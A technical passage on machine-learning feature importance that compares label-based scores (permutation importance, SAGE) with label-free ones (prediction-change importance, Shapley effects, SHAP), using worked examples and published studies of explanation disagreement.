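These results show only that each label-based score agrees with its own label-free counterpart, not that all scores agree with each other or that they reliably describe the world.

Ewald and colleagues give a simpler model whose terms cancel on real data. The feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the label is unrelated to both, and the network computes $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ has a variance of 1, its permutation importance and prediction-change importance are both 2. The scores are equal even though $x_1$ is unrelated to the label, because both depend on the network's output for inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which never occur in real data.

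In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, importance scores disagree for a reason other than labels. The outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and a third feature $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$ with correlation $\rho$. An ideal network ignores $Q$, so its permutation importance and prediction-change importance are both zero. But when $W$ is known and $Z$ is missing, $Q$ helps to predict the outcome, so its SAGE value and Shapley effect are both $\rho^2/6$. The difference comes from how each method removes features, though an analyst who compared only the SAGE value with prediction-change importance might attribute it to the labels.

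### A worked example

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features. The label is $2x_1$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The network has learned $2x_1 + x_2$, which has the correct coefficient for $x_1$ but wrongly includes $x_2$.

| Score | Uses labels | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | yes | 8 | 0 |
| Prediction-change importance | no | 8 | 2 |
| SAGE | yes | 4 | −1 |
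| Shapley effects | no | 4 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | no | 1.60 | 0.80 |

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives a formula for the Shapley effects of a linear function of independent features. Each effect is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so the effects here are 4 and 1. Owen and Prieur also show that a Shapley effect is never negative, so any negative SAGE value with conditional removal means the two methods disagree about that feature.

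Both label-based scores detect that $x_2$ doesn't help, but one is 0 and the other is −1. The mean squared errors explain why.

| Feature | Error with the feature intact | Error with the feature averaged out | Error with the feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

As with the ward in the hospital, SAGE averages out $x_2$, which removes the false effect and halves the error. Shuffling replaces one misleading value with another, so the error stays at 2. For $x_1$, shuffling raises the error more than averaging does, because it adds a wrong value as well as removing the right one.

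Software packages differ in the same way. Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of permutation importance in widely used random forest programs. Under one definition, the program shuffles the feature separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before measuring the error. When the features are independent and the forest is large, the resulting scores approach half those from the other two definitions.

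Mean absolute SHAP has no exact label-based counterpart among these scores. It is measured in the units of the label, while the other four are in squared units, so $x_1$ scores twice as much as $x_2$ instead of four times as much. Its ranking can also differ from SAGE's, even for an ideal network. In the earlier hospital example, mean absolute SHAP ranked intensive care last, behind ward, while Shapley effects placed it nearly level with surgery. If every prediction in that example were correct, SAGE would equal the Shapley effects, so its ranking would also differ from that of mean absolute SHAP. A conflict between a SHAP bar chart and a permutation importance chart is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the network.

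### How large the gap can be

The worked example extends to any linear network with independent features of variance 1. Let $a$ be the network's coefficient for a feature and $b$ the true coefficient. The four squared-error scores are then:

- prediction-change importance: $2a^2$;
- permutation importance: $2ab$;
- Shapley effect: $a^2$;
- SAGE: $a(2b - a)$.

| What the network learned | $a$ | $b$ | Prediction-change | Permutation | Shapley effect | SAGE |
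|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact effect | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Half the effect | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Too large an effect | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| An effect that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| An effect with the wrong sign | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label-based scores are higher when the network underuses a feature and lower when it overuses one. In the last row all four scores are zero, although the feature actually matters a great deal. No explanation of this network, with or without labels, can reveal an effect that the network has not learned.

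For networks in general, the size of the gap depends on the excess error, $\varepsilon$, which is the part of the mean squared error that the best possible network would avoid. Only this part of the residual is predictable from the inputs, so only this part can contribute to the residual term. If the features are independent, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\text{permutation importance} - P\big| \le \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon P},$$

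where $P$ is prediction-change importance. If the features are correlated, the limit is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon P}$. In the worked example, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $P$ is 2 for $x_2$, so the limit is 2, which is exactly the size of the gap.

The excess error of a real network is unknown, but it can't exceed the total held-out error. Suppose a network with independent features has a held-out mean squared error of 10, and two of its features have prediction-change scores of 80 and 20. The permutation importance of the stronger feature must be at least 80 − 40 = 40, and that of the weaker one at most 20 + 20 = 40. Labels therefore can't reverse the order of these two features, though they could if the network were less accurate or the scores were closer.

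*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) reaches a related result for SAGE, under assumptions that include a limit on how strongly features depend on one another. Apart from sampling error, the error in a feature's SAGE value is an average of the differences in excess error between sets with the feature and sets without it, so excess error common to both cancels. A network that is inaccurate overall can therefore still give accurate scores for some features, as the network in the worked example does for $x_1$.

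### Training data can hide the gap

Large networks can often fit their training labels exactly. When they do, every training residual is zero, so the residual term is zero for every feature and every shuffle. Permutation importance computed on the training data then equals prediction-change importance, even if the network has memorised noise. The same is true of SAGE and its label-free counterpart. An analyst who compares the two kinds of score on that data will therefore learn nothing about the network's errors.

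The fit doesn't have to be perfect. Linear regression by least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so the residual term, averaged over all possible shuffles, is again zero, however noisy the labels are. If the regression has given a useless feature a coefficient of 0.3, that feature will therefore have positive permutation importance on the training data.

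Khan and colleagues warn that errors measured on training data understate the true error, especially for flexible models. They therefore train repeatedly on about two-thirds of the data, compute permutation importance on the rest, and average the results. A comparison of the two kinds of score should use the same held-out examples for both, because using different examples would add another possible cause of disagreement.

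### Overfitting to useless features

In the experiment with 20 random features, Molnar and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The model learned only chance patterns, so features it relied on according to SHAP were irrelevant according to permutation importance on held-out data.

That permutation result holds for any model, not just XGBoost. When the features are unrelated to one another and to the label, shuffling one column produces a dataset with the same statistical properties as the original. The average error on new data therefore stays the same, so the expected permutation importance is zero. But prediction-change importance can be any size, depending on how much noise the network has learned.

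SAGE is more informative when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, because each SAGE value is then exactly minus the Shapley effect, and the features that the network overuses most have the most negative scores. Ewald and colleagues use the simplest case in a proof, where a network outputs $x_1$ and the label is unrelated to $x_1$. Letting the network use $x_1$ still changes its accuracy. If $x_1$ and the label both have a variance of 1, the SAGE value of $x_1$ is −1. A permutation importance near zero could mean that the network ignores a feature or that it uses the feature without benefit, and a label-free score can distinguish the two.

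Overfitting may affect some features more than others. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) describes a bias in SHAP scores towards high-entropy features, such as those with many different values. These features give a tree more places to split the data, and so more chances to fit noise. Loecher's correction splits the sample and uses the split to shrink the scores, which also helps to identify which features the forest has overfitted.

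### Poor calibration

A network is calibrated if, among all cases for which it makes the same prediction, the average label equals that prediction. For example, the cases for which it predicts 4 have an average label of 4. Poor calibration makes the two kinds of score differ, but they may still rank the features in the same order.

Suppose a network's predictions are too extreme, each $c$ times as far from the average as it should be. With independent features, this multiplies permutation importance by $c$ and prediction-change importance by $c^2$, compared with an ideal network. Each factor is the same for every feature, so both rankings stay correct. It also multiplies SAGE values by $c(2 - c)$. If $c$ is above 2, they all become negative and the ranking reverses, because the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

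Good calibration doesn't guarantee agreement either. Let the true outcome be $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ plus noise, with independent standard normal features, and let the network compute $x_1 + x_2$. The network overuses $x_2$ exactly as much as it underuses $x_1$, so it is perfectly calibrated. Prediction-change importance is 2 for both features, but permutation importance is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

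A single label-based score can be misleading when a classifier is overconfident. Suppose half of all patients test positive for a disease, which affects 80% of those who test positive and 20% of those who test negative. One network outputs these true probabilities, and another outputs 99% and 1%. Both are 80% accurate if they predict the more probable outcome, even though the second is overconfident.

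| Score under cross-entropy | Network with true probabilities | Overconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.42 | 1.38 |
| Expected divergence after shuffling (label-free) | 0.42 | 2.25 |
| SAGE | 0.19 | −0.24 |

Overconfidence more than triples the test's permutation importance, because shuffling now produces some extremely confident wrong answers. The test's SAGE value becomes negative, because the overconfident network has a higher loss than one that gives every patient a probability of 50%. Both calculations are correct. The test result is useful, but the network uses it badly.

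### Errors in the labels

Recorded labels are often wrong, and the effect on importance scores depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each held-out label contains an extra random error that averages zero for every input. This error adds to the residual, but its product with $D$ averages to zero. Under squared error, the expected permutation importance and the expected SAGE value therefore stay the same. Noise in the training labels can change both scores, because it can change the network.

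Random errors in the labels make a permutation score less precise. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, they add about $4\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]/n$ to the variance of a score computed from $n$ examples. In the worked example, errors with a standard deviation of 5 would alone give $x_1$'s score of 8 a standard error of about 0.9 with 1,000 examples. Prediction-change importance wouldn't be affected, because it doesn't use labels. When labels are scarce and noisy, an apparent gap between the two scores may be due to chance.

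This protection against random errors is particular to squared error. Suppose a network predicts hospital stays perfectly, and shuffling a feature moves each prediction up or down by one day. Under mean absolute error, the feature scores 1. If the recorded stays are instead five days too long or too short at random, shuffling changes each five-day error to four or six days. The average error stays at five days, so the feature's score falls to 0.

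In classification, label errors can't average to zero in the same way, because an incorrect label of 1 is always too high. If a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are reversed and the features are independent, every expected permutation score falls by 20%, under either squared error or cross-entropy. The ranking stays the same, but the permutation scores no longer match the label-free scores, which don't change.

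Mistakes in the labels are more serious when they depend on the inputs. In the hospital example, suppose that staff in ward A record every stay as two days longer than it was. Relative to the new average, ward A's labels are a day too high and ward B's a day too low, which is the false pattern the network has learned. Every recorded stay is now one day longer than the network predicts, and this constant residual adds nothing to the residual term. Ward's permutation importance therefore rises from 0 to 2, and its SAGE value rises from −1 to 1. All the scores now agree that the ward matters, but only because of a clerical error. Held-out data does not prevent this if it comes from the same records.

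### Shifts in the data

A network that was accurate when trained can become inaccurate when the world changes. Suppose the true effect of $x_1$ in the worked example falls from 2 to 0.5, perhaps because a new treatment has made a risk factor less dangerous. The network still computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs look the same, so prediction-change importance for $x_1$ stays at 8 and its Shapley effect at 4. Only scores that use recent labels can reveal the change. With those labels, permutation importance falls from 8 to 2 and SAGE from 4 to −2.

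A change in the inputs alone need not make the two kinds of score differ. If the standard deviation of $x_1$ doubles and its true effect is still 2, all four squared-error scores for $x_1$ quadruple, and the label-based scores still agree with their label-free counterparts. The scores can differ when the new inputs lie where the network had little training data. For example, a network trained on low doses of a drug might have learned that each extra milligram helps, when the benefit levels off at higher doses. For patients on high doses, its predictions would depend too strongly on dose, and the label-based scores for dose would fall below the label-free ones even though the drug's effect had not changed.

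Faulty inputs can have a similar effect. In their experiment with bank marketing calls, Covert and colleagues also changed the units of call duration from minutes to seconds or hours in the test data. The model's accuracy fell, and comparing the SAGE values with those from correctly recorded data identified duration as the cause. Such a large change of units would probably affect label-free scores too, because it changes how much the inputs vary. Their other test moved every month forward by one, which changes the variation much less, so a label-free score could easily miss it.

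## Comparing two rankings of the same network

A permutation importance chart and a SHAP chart for the same network often rank the features differently. The two charts usually differ in more than their use of labels. They may be computed on different examples, with features removed in different ways and results averaged differently. To find out how the labels affect the ranking, an analyst has to match everything else.

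### Changing only the labels

A fair comparison keeps six things the same:

- the network, because retraining can change which features it relies on;
- the examples, which should be held-out data, because residuals on training data can be close to zero;
- the output, because a classifier's logits and probabilities can give different rankings;
- the grouping of features, so that if one method treats four columns encoding the season as a single feature, the other does too;
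- the way of removing a feature;
- the summary, so that both scores are global and both average in the same way.

The easiest way to match all six is to run one method twice:

1. Compute the label-based score on held-out examples.
2. Save the network's outputs for those examples.
3. Put the outputs in place of the labels and compute the score again, with the same shuffles or draws.
4. Subtract the second score from the first for each feature.

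Only the labels differ between the two runs, so any difference in the results comes from them. For permutation importance under squared error, the second run gives prediction-change importance, and it differs from the first by the residual term derived earlier. The same steps work for SAGE. For LOCO, the analyst replaces only the labels used for scoring and keeps the networks already trained.

The difference still varies by chance. In the earlier table of four hospital patients, one shuffle gave surgery a score of 24 and another gave 12. With the network's outputs as labels, both shuffles give 18. The score averages 18 over all shuffles with either set of labels, so the gaps of +6 and −6 come from the choice of shuffle.

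For a classifier under cross-entropy, the replacement label should be the full set of predicted probabilities, not only the most probable class. Suppose the network gives a patient a 60% chance of disease, and shuffling a feature raises this to 70%. If the replacement label is "disease", the loss falls by 0.15, as if the feature had been harmful. If the label is 60% disease and 40% no disease, the loss rises by 0.02, which correctly reflects the change in the output. When software accepts only single classes, the analyst can draw each label at random from the network's probabilities and average over many draws. When the metric is accuracy, the most probable class is the right replacement label, and the score is the share of predictions whose class changes after shuffling.

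### A comparison that blames the labels too much

Suppose a larger hospital network has six independent features. One of them, intensive care, adds 30 days to the prediction for one patient in 100. The other five are each +1 for half the patients and −1 for the rest, and the network multiplies each by a coefficient. The table compares those coefficients with the true ones and gives three importance scores, with ranks in brackets.

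| Feature | Network's coefficient | True coefficient | Permutation importance | Same score with outputs as labels | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 3 | 3 | 18 (1) | 18 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Intensive care | 30 | 30 | 17.8 (2) | 17.8 (2) | 0.59 (5) |
| Emergency admission | 1.5 | 2 | 6 (3) | 4.5 (4) | 1.5 (3) |
| Over 65 | 2 | 1 | 4 (4) | 8 (3) | 2 (2) |
| Living alone | 0.5 | 1 | 1 (5) | 0.5 (6) | 0.5 (6) |
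| Ward | 1 | 0 | 0 (6) | 2 (5) | 1 (4) |

Intensive care falls from second place in permutation importance to fifth in SHAP because SHAP charts rank features by their average absolute SHAP value, as in the earlier intensive care example. Averaging the squares of the SHAP values instead gives the same ranking as the middle score. The labels don't cause the fall, since replacing them leaves intensive care in second place, but you could not tell this from permutation importance and SHAP alone. The labels do explain why age and emergency admission change places, and why ward comes last.

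### Measuring agreement

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. The top three features are surgery, intensive care and emergency admission under permutation importance, and surgery, age and emergency admission under SHAP, so the overlap is two-thirds. The other two pairs of columns also have an overlap of two-thirds, so this measure can't show which change mattered more.

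Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ features, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For permutation importance and SHAP, the squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/210 = 0.49. Replacing the labels changes the ranking only a little, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two versions. The second version has a correlation of 0.66 with SHAP, so the summary made more difference than the labels. A weakness of rank correlation is that it counts a swap at the bottom of the list as much as a swap at the top.

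Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Suppose a network computes 3 · surgery + ward + 0.1 · age, and the average patient is 60. For a 45-year-old who had major surgery in ward B, gradient times input gives surgery +3 and age +4.5, while SHAP gives surgery +3 and age −1.5. Ward scores −1 in both. Surgery and age are the top two features under both methods, but only surgery has the same sign, so the sign agreement is one half. The signs for age differ because gradient times input compares the patient with someone aged zero, while SHAP compares the patient with the average.

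The signs of SHAP and LossSHAP values are harder to compare, because SHAP explains the prediction and LossSHAP explains its error. For global scores, a clearly negative permutation importance always disagrees with prediction-change importance, which can't be negative.

All of these measures need to be compared with chance. Two random rankings of six features share at least two of their top three half the time. In the bike-rental example from Ewald and colleagues, permutation importance and LOCO shared four of their top six features. The other two were month and year for permutation importance, and wind speed and weather for LOCO. With 12 features, random rankings would share four or more of their top six about 28% of the time, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of agreement.

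### How much disagreement chance explains

A single method's ranking can also change when the examples or shuffles change. In the hospital example with six features, a sample of 1,000 patients contains about ten who needed intensive care, give or take three. The permutation importance of intensive care therefore typically falls between 12 and 24, and it ranks above surgery in roughly half of all samples. If two runs differ only in the order of these two features, their rank correlation is 0.94 instead of 1.

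An analyst can measure this by resampling the examples with replacement, using fresh shuffles and recomputing the ranking, perhaps 50 times. The correlations between runs show how much disagreement to expect when the method stays the same. If two runs of permutation importance typically have a correlation of 0.9, this variation is enough to explain a correlation of 0.89 between a label-based ranking and a label-free one, but a correlation of 0.49 needs further explanation.

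The two methods should then also be compared on different samples. On the same sample, both are affected by the same chance variation, which can make them agree with each other better than either agrees with itself across different samples. A single feature can be tested more precisely by using the same samples and shuffles for both methods, subtracting one score from the other in each repeat, and checking whether the differences cluster away from zero.

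Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They repeated each analysis 100 times on different random splits of the data and found that agreement was often low, both within and between methods. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance for a random forest scored over 0.9 for agreement between its own rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method scored below 0.3.

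But Gan and colleagues trained a new model for each split, so their results include changes in what the models learned. That is the right design for judging a whole training procedure, but it would overstate how much chance can explain disagreement between two rankings of one fixed network.

### Six explanations of the same prediction

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of conflicting explanations, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. All six methods are local and none uses labels, so labels played no part in the disagreements.

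The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought scores from different methods could not be compared directly. Label replacement avoids this problem because both runs measure importance in the same units.

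The tests covered two tables of data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One table, the COMPAS dataset on criminal defendants, has seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the news articles held the same rank in both explanations.

How bad the COMPAS results look depends on k, the number of top features compared. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features and counted an average overlap below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement. Two sets of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, so even completely opposed rankings would have an overlap of 0.6, which looks like mild disagreement. Random rankings average 0.71. The negative rank correlations are better evidence of disagreement, although with only seven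 features, two weakly related methods can easily produce one by chance on a single prediction.

On the tables, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern matches Koenen and Wright's division between methods that measure sensitivity and methods that use a reference point.

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored a few large regions of each photograph, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. Because both the methods and the grouping of features differed, these correlations don't show that LIME and Kernel SHAP are more reliable.

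### Predicting deaths among older patients

Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues compared a label-based score with a label-free one in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*. They used the medical records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who had visited a general practitioner. Their model, a logistic regression with 50 features, predicted whether a patient would die within 90 days.

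The researchers ranked the features by permutation importance, SHAP and the size of the model's coefficients. Permutation importance and SHAP shared only two of their top five features, a corneal ulcer and a disorder of the pelvic blood vessels, although these were the top two in both lists. Two random rankings of 50 features would share at least two of their top five about 7% of the time. Some features ranked very differently across the three methods. For example, recent use of goserelin, a hormone drug used to treat prostate cancer, came 4th by SHAP, 27th by permutation importance and 45th by coefficient.

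Markus and colleagues point out that permutation importance explains performance, while SHAP and coefficients explain predictions. That difference can't account for the whole pattern, because the coefficients are label-free, like SHAP, but shared three of their top five features with each of the other two methods.

The two methods differed in more than their use of labels. Permutation importance used the drop in accuracy, and only 1.9% of patients died. Accuracy normally counts a patient as predicted to die only if the predicted probability is above 50%, so shuffling a feature changes the score only if it moves a patient across that threshold, whereas SHAP responds to every change in the output. The researchers also computed SHAP on a random sample of 1,000 patients, which might include very few with a rare condition, and used more data for permutation importance.

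The averaging may matter too. The study describes averaging each feature's Shapley values and then ranking the features by absolute value. If the signed values were averaged, positive and negative values would largely have cancelled, and the SHAP ranking would partly reflect which patients were in the sample. Replacing the recorded deaths with the model's predicted classes would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the labels.

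In a follow-up, *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2023) modified four real datasets to study how data complexity affects disagreement.

### Permutation importance without labels

A shared name can hide a difference in labels. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, trained networks to predict schizophrenia from 290,522 positions in the genome where people's DNA varies. They compared saliency maps, integrated gradients and a method they call permutation feature importance. For person $x$ and position $j$, their permutation score is

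$$\big|f(x) - f(x^{(j)})\big|,$$

where $x^{(j)}$ has a random value at position $j$. This compares two outputs and contains no label, so it is a relative of prediction-change importance. All three methods are therefore label-free, and the study can't show what labels add.

The comparison is otherwise well matched. The researchers applied all three methods to the same networks and the same people, scaled each person's scores to add up to 1 and averaged them. They also trained ten networks from different random starting points and favoured positions that scored highly in many of them.

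The formula does not use labels, but the researchers still used them in one place, to choose which examples to average. They computed the scores only for people with schizophrenia or, in their simulations, for examples with the simulated condition. Wrong diagnoses would change that selection, so the procedure as a whole uses labels by the wrong-label test described earlier.

Yelmen and colleagues measured changes in the output because each position has only a tiny effect, which a measure like accuracy could miss. Squared error can register tiny changes, but the labels add a lot of noise. Suppose shuffling one position typically changes the predicted probability by 0.001 and the typical residual is 0.3. Because of the residual, each person's squared error then rises or falls by about 0.0006, while the label-free part of the score is only 0.000001. If the residuals are unrelated to the changes,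 it would take about 360,000 people for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the label-free part, and the study had 9,139.

The label-free score avoids this noise, but it can also be high for positions that the network uses only because of chance patterns. The researchers trained ten more networks on shuffled diagnoses to estimate how high chance patterns alone can push the score.

### Sensitivity and relevance in topology

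In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) used importance scores to study a question in pure mathematics. Each three-dimensional shape in their data has an infinite series of whole numbers called the Ẑ-invariant. They trained networks to work out properties of a shape from the first 10,000 terms of its series. One such property is whether the shape is a homology sphere, meaning that its holes have the same basic algebraic description as those of an ordinary sphere.

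Individual terms of the series are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the first network's outputs from ten features that mathematicians understand. These include the determinant of a matrix that describes the shape and the average gap between nonzero terms. They then ranked the ten features by saliency, permutation importance and SHAP.

Robinson and colleagues describe saliency as a measure of local sensitivity, and permutation importance and SHAP as measures of global relevance. Their main example is the largest number in the series. Saliency sometimes ranked this feature highly even though permutation importance and SHAP did not, and even though it was less useful in tests that removed it or used it alone. This can happen when the output responds steeply to a feature whose value rarely changes much.

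The published rankings only partly support this division. The study covers six classification tasks and gives the top three features for each method, so two methods can share at most 18 places. Random rankings would share about five. The table gives the number of shared places when the first network received the full series and when it received only the nonzero terms with their positions.

| Methods compared | Full series | Nonzero terms |
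|---|---|---|
| Saliency and permutation importance | 11 | 12 |
| Saliency and SHAP | 14 | 11 |
| Permutation importance and SHAP | 13 | 15 |

With the full series, SHAP agreed slightly more with saliency than with permutation importance. The expected grouping appeared only with the nonzero terms. The second network also imitated the first much better with those terms, explaining 85% to 99% of the variance in the first network's outputs on new data, compared with 19% to 73% with the full series.

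That improvement could help explain why permutation importance and SHAP moved closer together. Permutation importance measured the second network's error against the first network's outputs, which served as labels. As the second network's errors shrink, this score approaches the version computed without labels. With only six tasks, though, the change in overlap could easily have another cause.

The true mathematical labels affected these scores only through the training of the first network. The three methods also differ in how they change a feature and how they average, so comparing sensitivity with relevance is not the same as comparing explanations with and without labels.

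### Does disagreement undermine trust?

Krishna and colleagues take disagreement as a warning that people may be relying on misleading explanations when they make important decisions. Their evidence includes the measured disagreements and a second study with 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. The researchers showed each participant five pairs of explanations, chosen because the two in each pair disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient times input only 7%. Common reasons were that a method was newer or had better theory behind it, or that its explanation matched their intuition.

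The paper also reports that 86% of participants resolved disagreements with rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five were unsure, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. This is good evidence that some practitioners lack a sound way to choose between explanations, but the study did not test whether any explanation was wrong or led to worse decisions.

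*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues instead that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method makes its own choices, such as which baseline to use and what it means for a feature to be absent. Its evidence is mathematical and comes from a review of 105 works. Comparing definitions can prove that two methods measure different things, but it can't show how much of their disagreement on a real dataset comes from those differences and how much from noise. The review also covers only explanations of individual predictions, so its list of choices leaves out whether to use labels.

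In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) proved that partial dependence, SHAP and a label-free version of permutation importance must all agree if they use the same reference data and the network has no interactions between features. Partial dependence measures how the average output varies with one feature. Their example of a model with interactions has independent features between −1 and 1, and outputs $x_0$ when $x_1 \geq 0$, and $x_2$ otherwise.

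Their formulas give these global scores, with squared SHAP values averaged over the data:

| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| $x_2$ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 |

The feature $x_1$ ties for first by one measure, but partial dependence gives it zero importance because the model's average output is zero whether it uses $x_0$ or $x_2$. Permutation importance gives $x_1$ full credit for determining which of the two the model uses, and SHAP gives it part of that credit. No labels or sampling errors are involved, so the scores differ because they measure different quantities. Even so, Laberge and colleagues argue that these methods are trustworthy only when they agree, because interactions are hard to interpret.

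That standard seems too strict for someone with a specific question. An analyst who wants to know whether $x_1$ can affect the output can get a clear answer from permutation importance, and the zero from partial dependence is no reason to doubt it. The standard makes more sense for a reader who sees one bar chart and doesn't know what it measures.

Christoph Molnar is more optimistic. In Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he writes that permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP usually gave him a coherent picture of a model. He calls this evidence anecdotal. He also used the methods for different jobs, such as ranking features, plotting their effects and explaining single predictions, so their results can be consistent without producing the same ranking.

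Molnar also shows that SHAP values recover the known effects in linear models and in other models that add up a separate effect for each feature. These models have no interactions, and Laberge and colleagues prove that the methods must agree in that case. Molnar's examples are therefore a good reason to trust SHAP on simple models, but they give little evidence of how often rankings agree for neural networks, which can learn complicated interactions.

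## Finding the cause when the rankings still differ

Replacing the labels with the network's outputs shows how much of the disagreement between the rankings comes from the labels. If the rankings still differ and resampling rules out chance, the most likely causes are correlated features, interactions, and averages that hide subgroups. For local scores, a difference in baselines can also be enough to reverse a ranking. Checking for correlated features takes the least computation, because it needs only the data and a few runs of the network. Checking whether another equally accurate network would give a different ranking takes the most, because it requires training more networks.

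### Correlated features

Shuffling one of two correlated features can create impossible rows, like the retired children mentioned earlier. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of pregnant men, for a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. The model has learned nothing about such patients, but its predictions for them still count towards the score.

Methods that replace a feature with values consistent with the other features avoid impossible inputs, but they measure something different. Suppose a network correctly computes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, where each feature has a variance of 1. The first two are correlated, and $x_3$ is independent of both. The network makes no avoidable errors, so each feature's score is the same with or without labels.

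| How the method removes a feature | $x_1$ or $x_2$, correlation 0.9 | $x_1$ or $x_2$, correlation −0.9 | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional draws, one feature at a time | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Conditional draws, Shapley values | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Shuffling ranks the three features equally because their coefficients are equal. Conditional draws replace $x_1$ with a value close to the original, because $x_1$ can mostly be predicted from $x_2$, so the importance score of $x_1$ is 81% lower than with shuffling. Retraining lowers the score by the same proportion because the new network can use $x_2$ to make up for $x_1$, which Hooker and Mentch call the compensation effect.

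Shapley values share credit between correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ also gets credit for the information it carries about $x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score almost twice as much as $x_3$. At −0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly cancel in most rows, so they share little credit.

As in earlier examples, even an unused feature can get credit. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to data with three useful features and one noise feature, all correlated at 0.9. With conditional draws, every feature, including the noise feature, had a similarly large effect when it was the only one available, but only a small effect when the other three were already available.

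Researchers disagree about which of these scores is correct. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* treats the conditional score as correct. In its test case, two features with a correlation of 0.9 have true scores of 0.033, while independent features with the same coefficient have true scores of 0.176. By this standard, a method that scores them all equally fails.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that the scores should be equal because a feature's score should depend only on its own direct effect on the output. They consider underrating correlated features as serious a problem as extrapolating. Their method changes a feature in small steps near real rows and adds up the changes in output, which avoids most impossible inputs without shrinking the score. They point out that someone may later be able to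 control two features separately, even if the features always moved together in the training data. Their definition is more useful then, but a hospital deciding which of two overlapping tests to drop needs the conditional score.

Shuffling correlated features as a block, keeping each row's pair of values intact, is a simple way to measure their combined effect. In the example, shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives a score of 7.6 when their correlation is 0.9 and 0.4 when it is −0.9. Shuffling them separately gives each a score of 2 in both cases.

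### Signs that a network is extrapolating

Shuffling does no harm in that example because the network's formula is correct even for impossible inputs. But a trained network may be accurate only near its training data. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, with $x_2$ strongly correlated with $x_1$. The networks' outputs varied much more in regions without data, and shuffling puts many rows in those regions.

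In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. For neural networks and random forests, shuffling ranked these two above independent features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. For linear regression, it ranked the features correctly. When *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* repeated the test with different software, the two features' scores were inflated only for the random forest. For the neural network, they stayed close to the scores of independent features. Correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that shuffling has distorted a particular network's scores.

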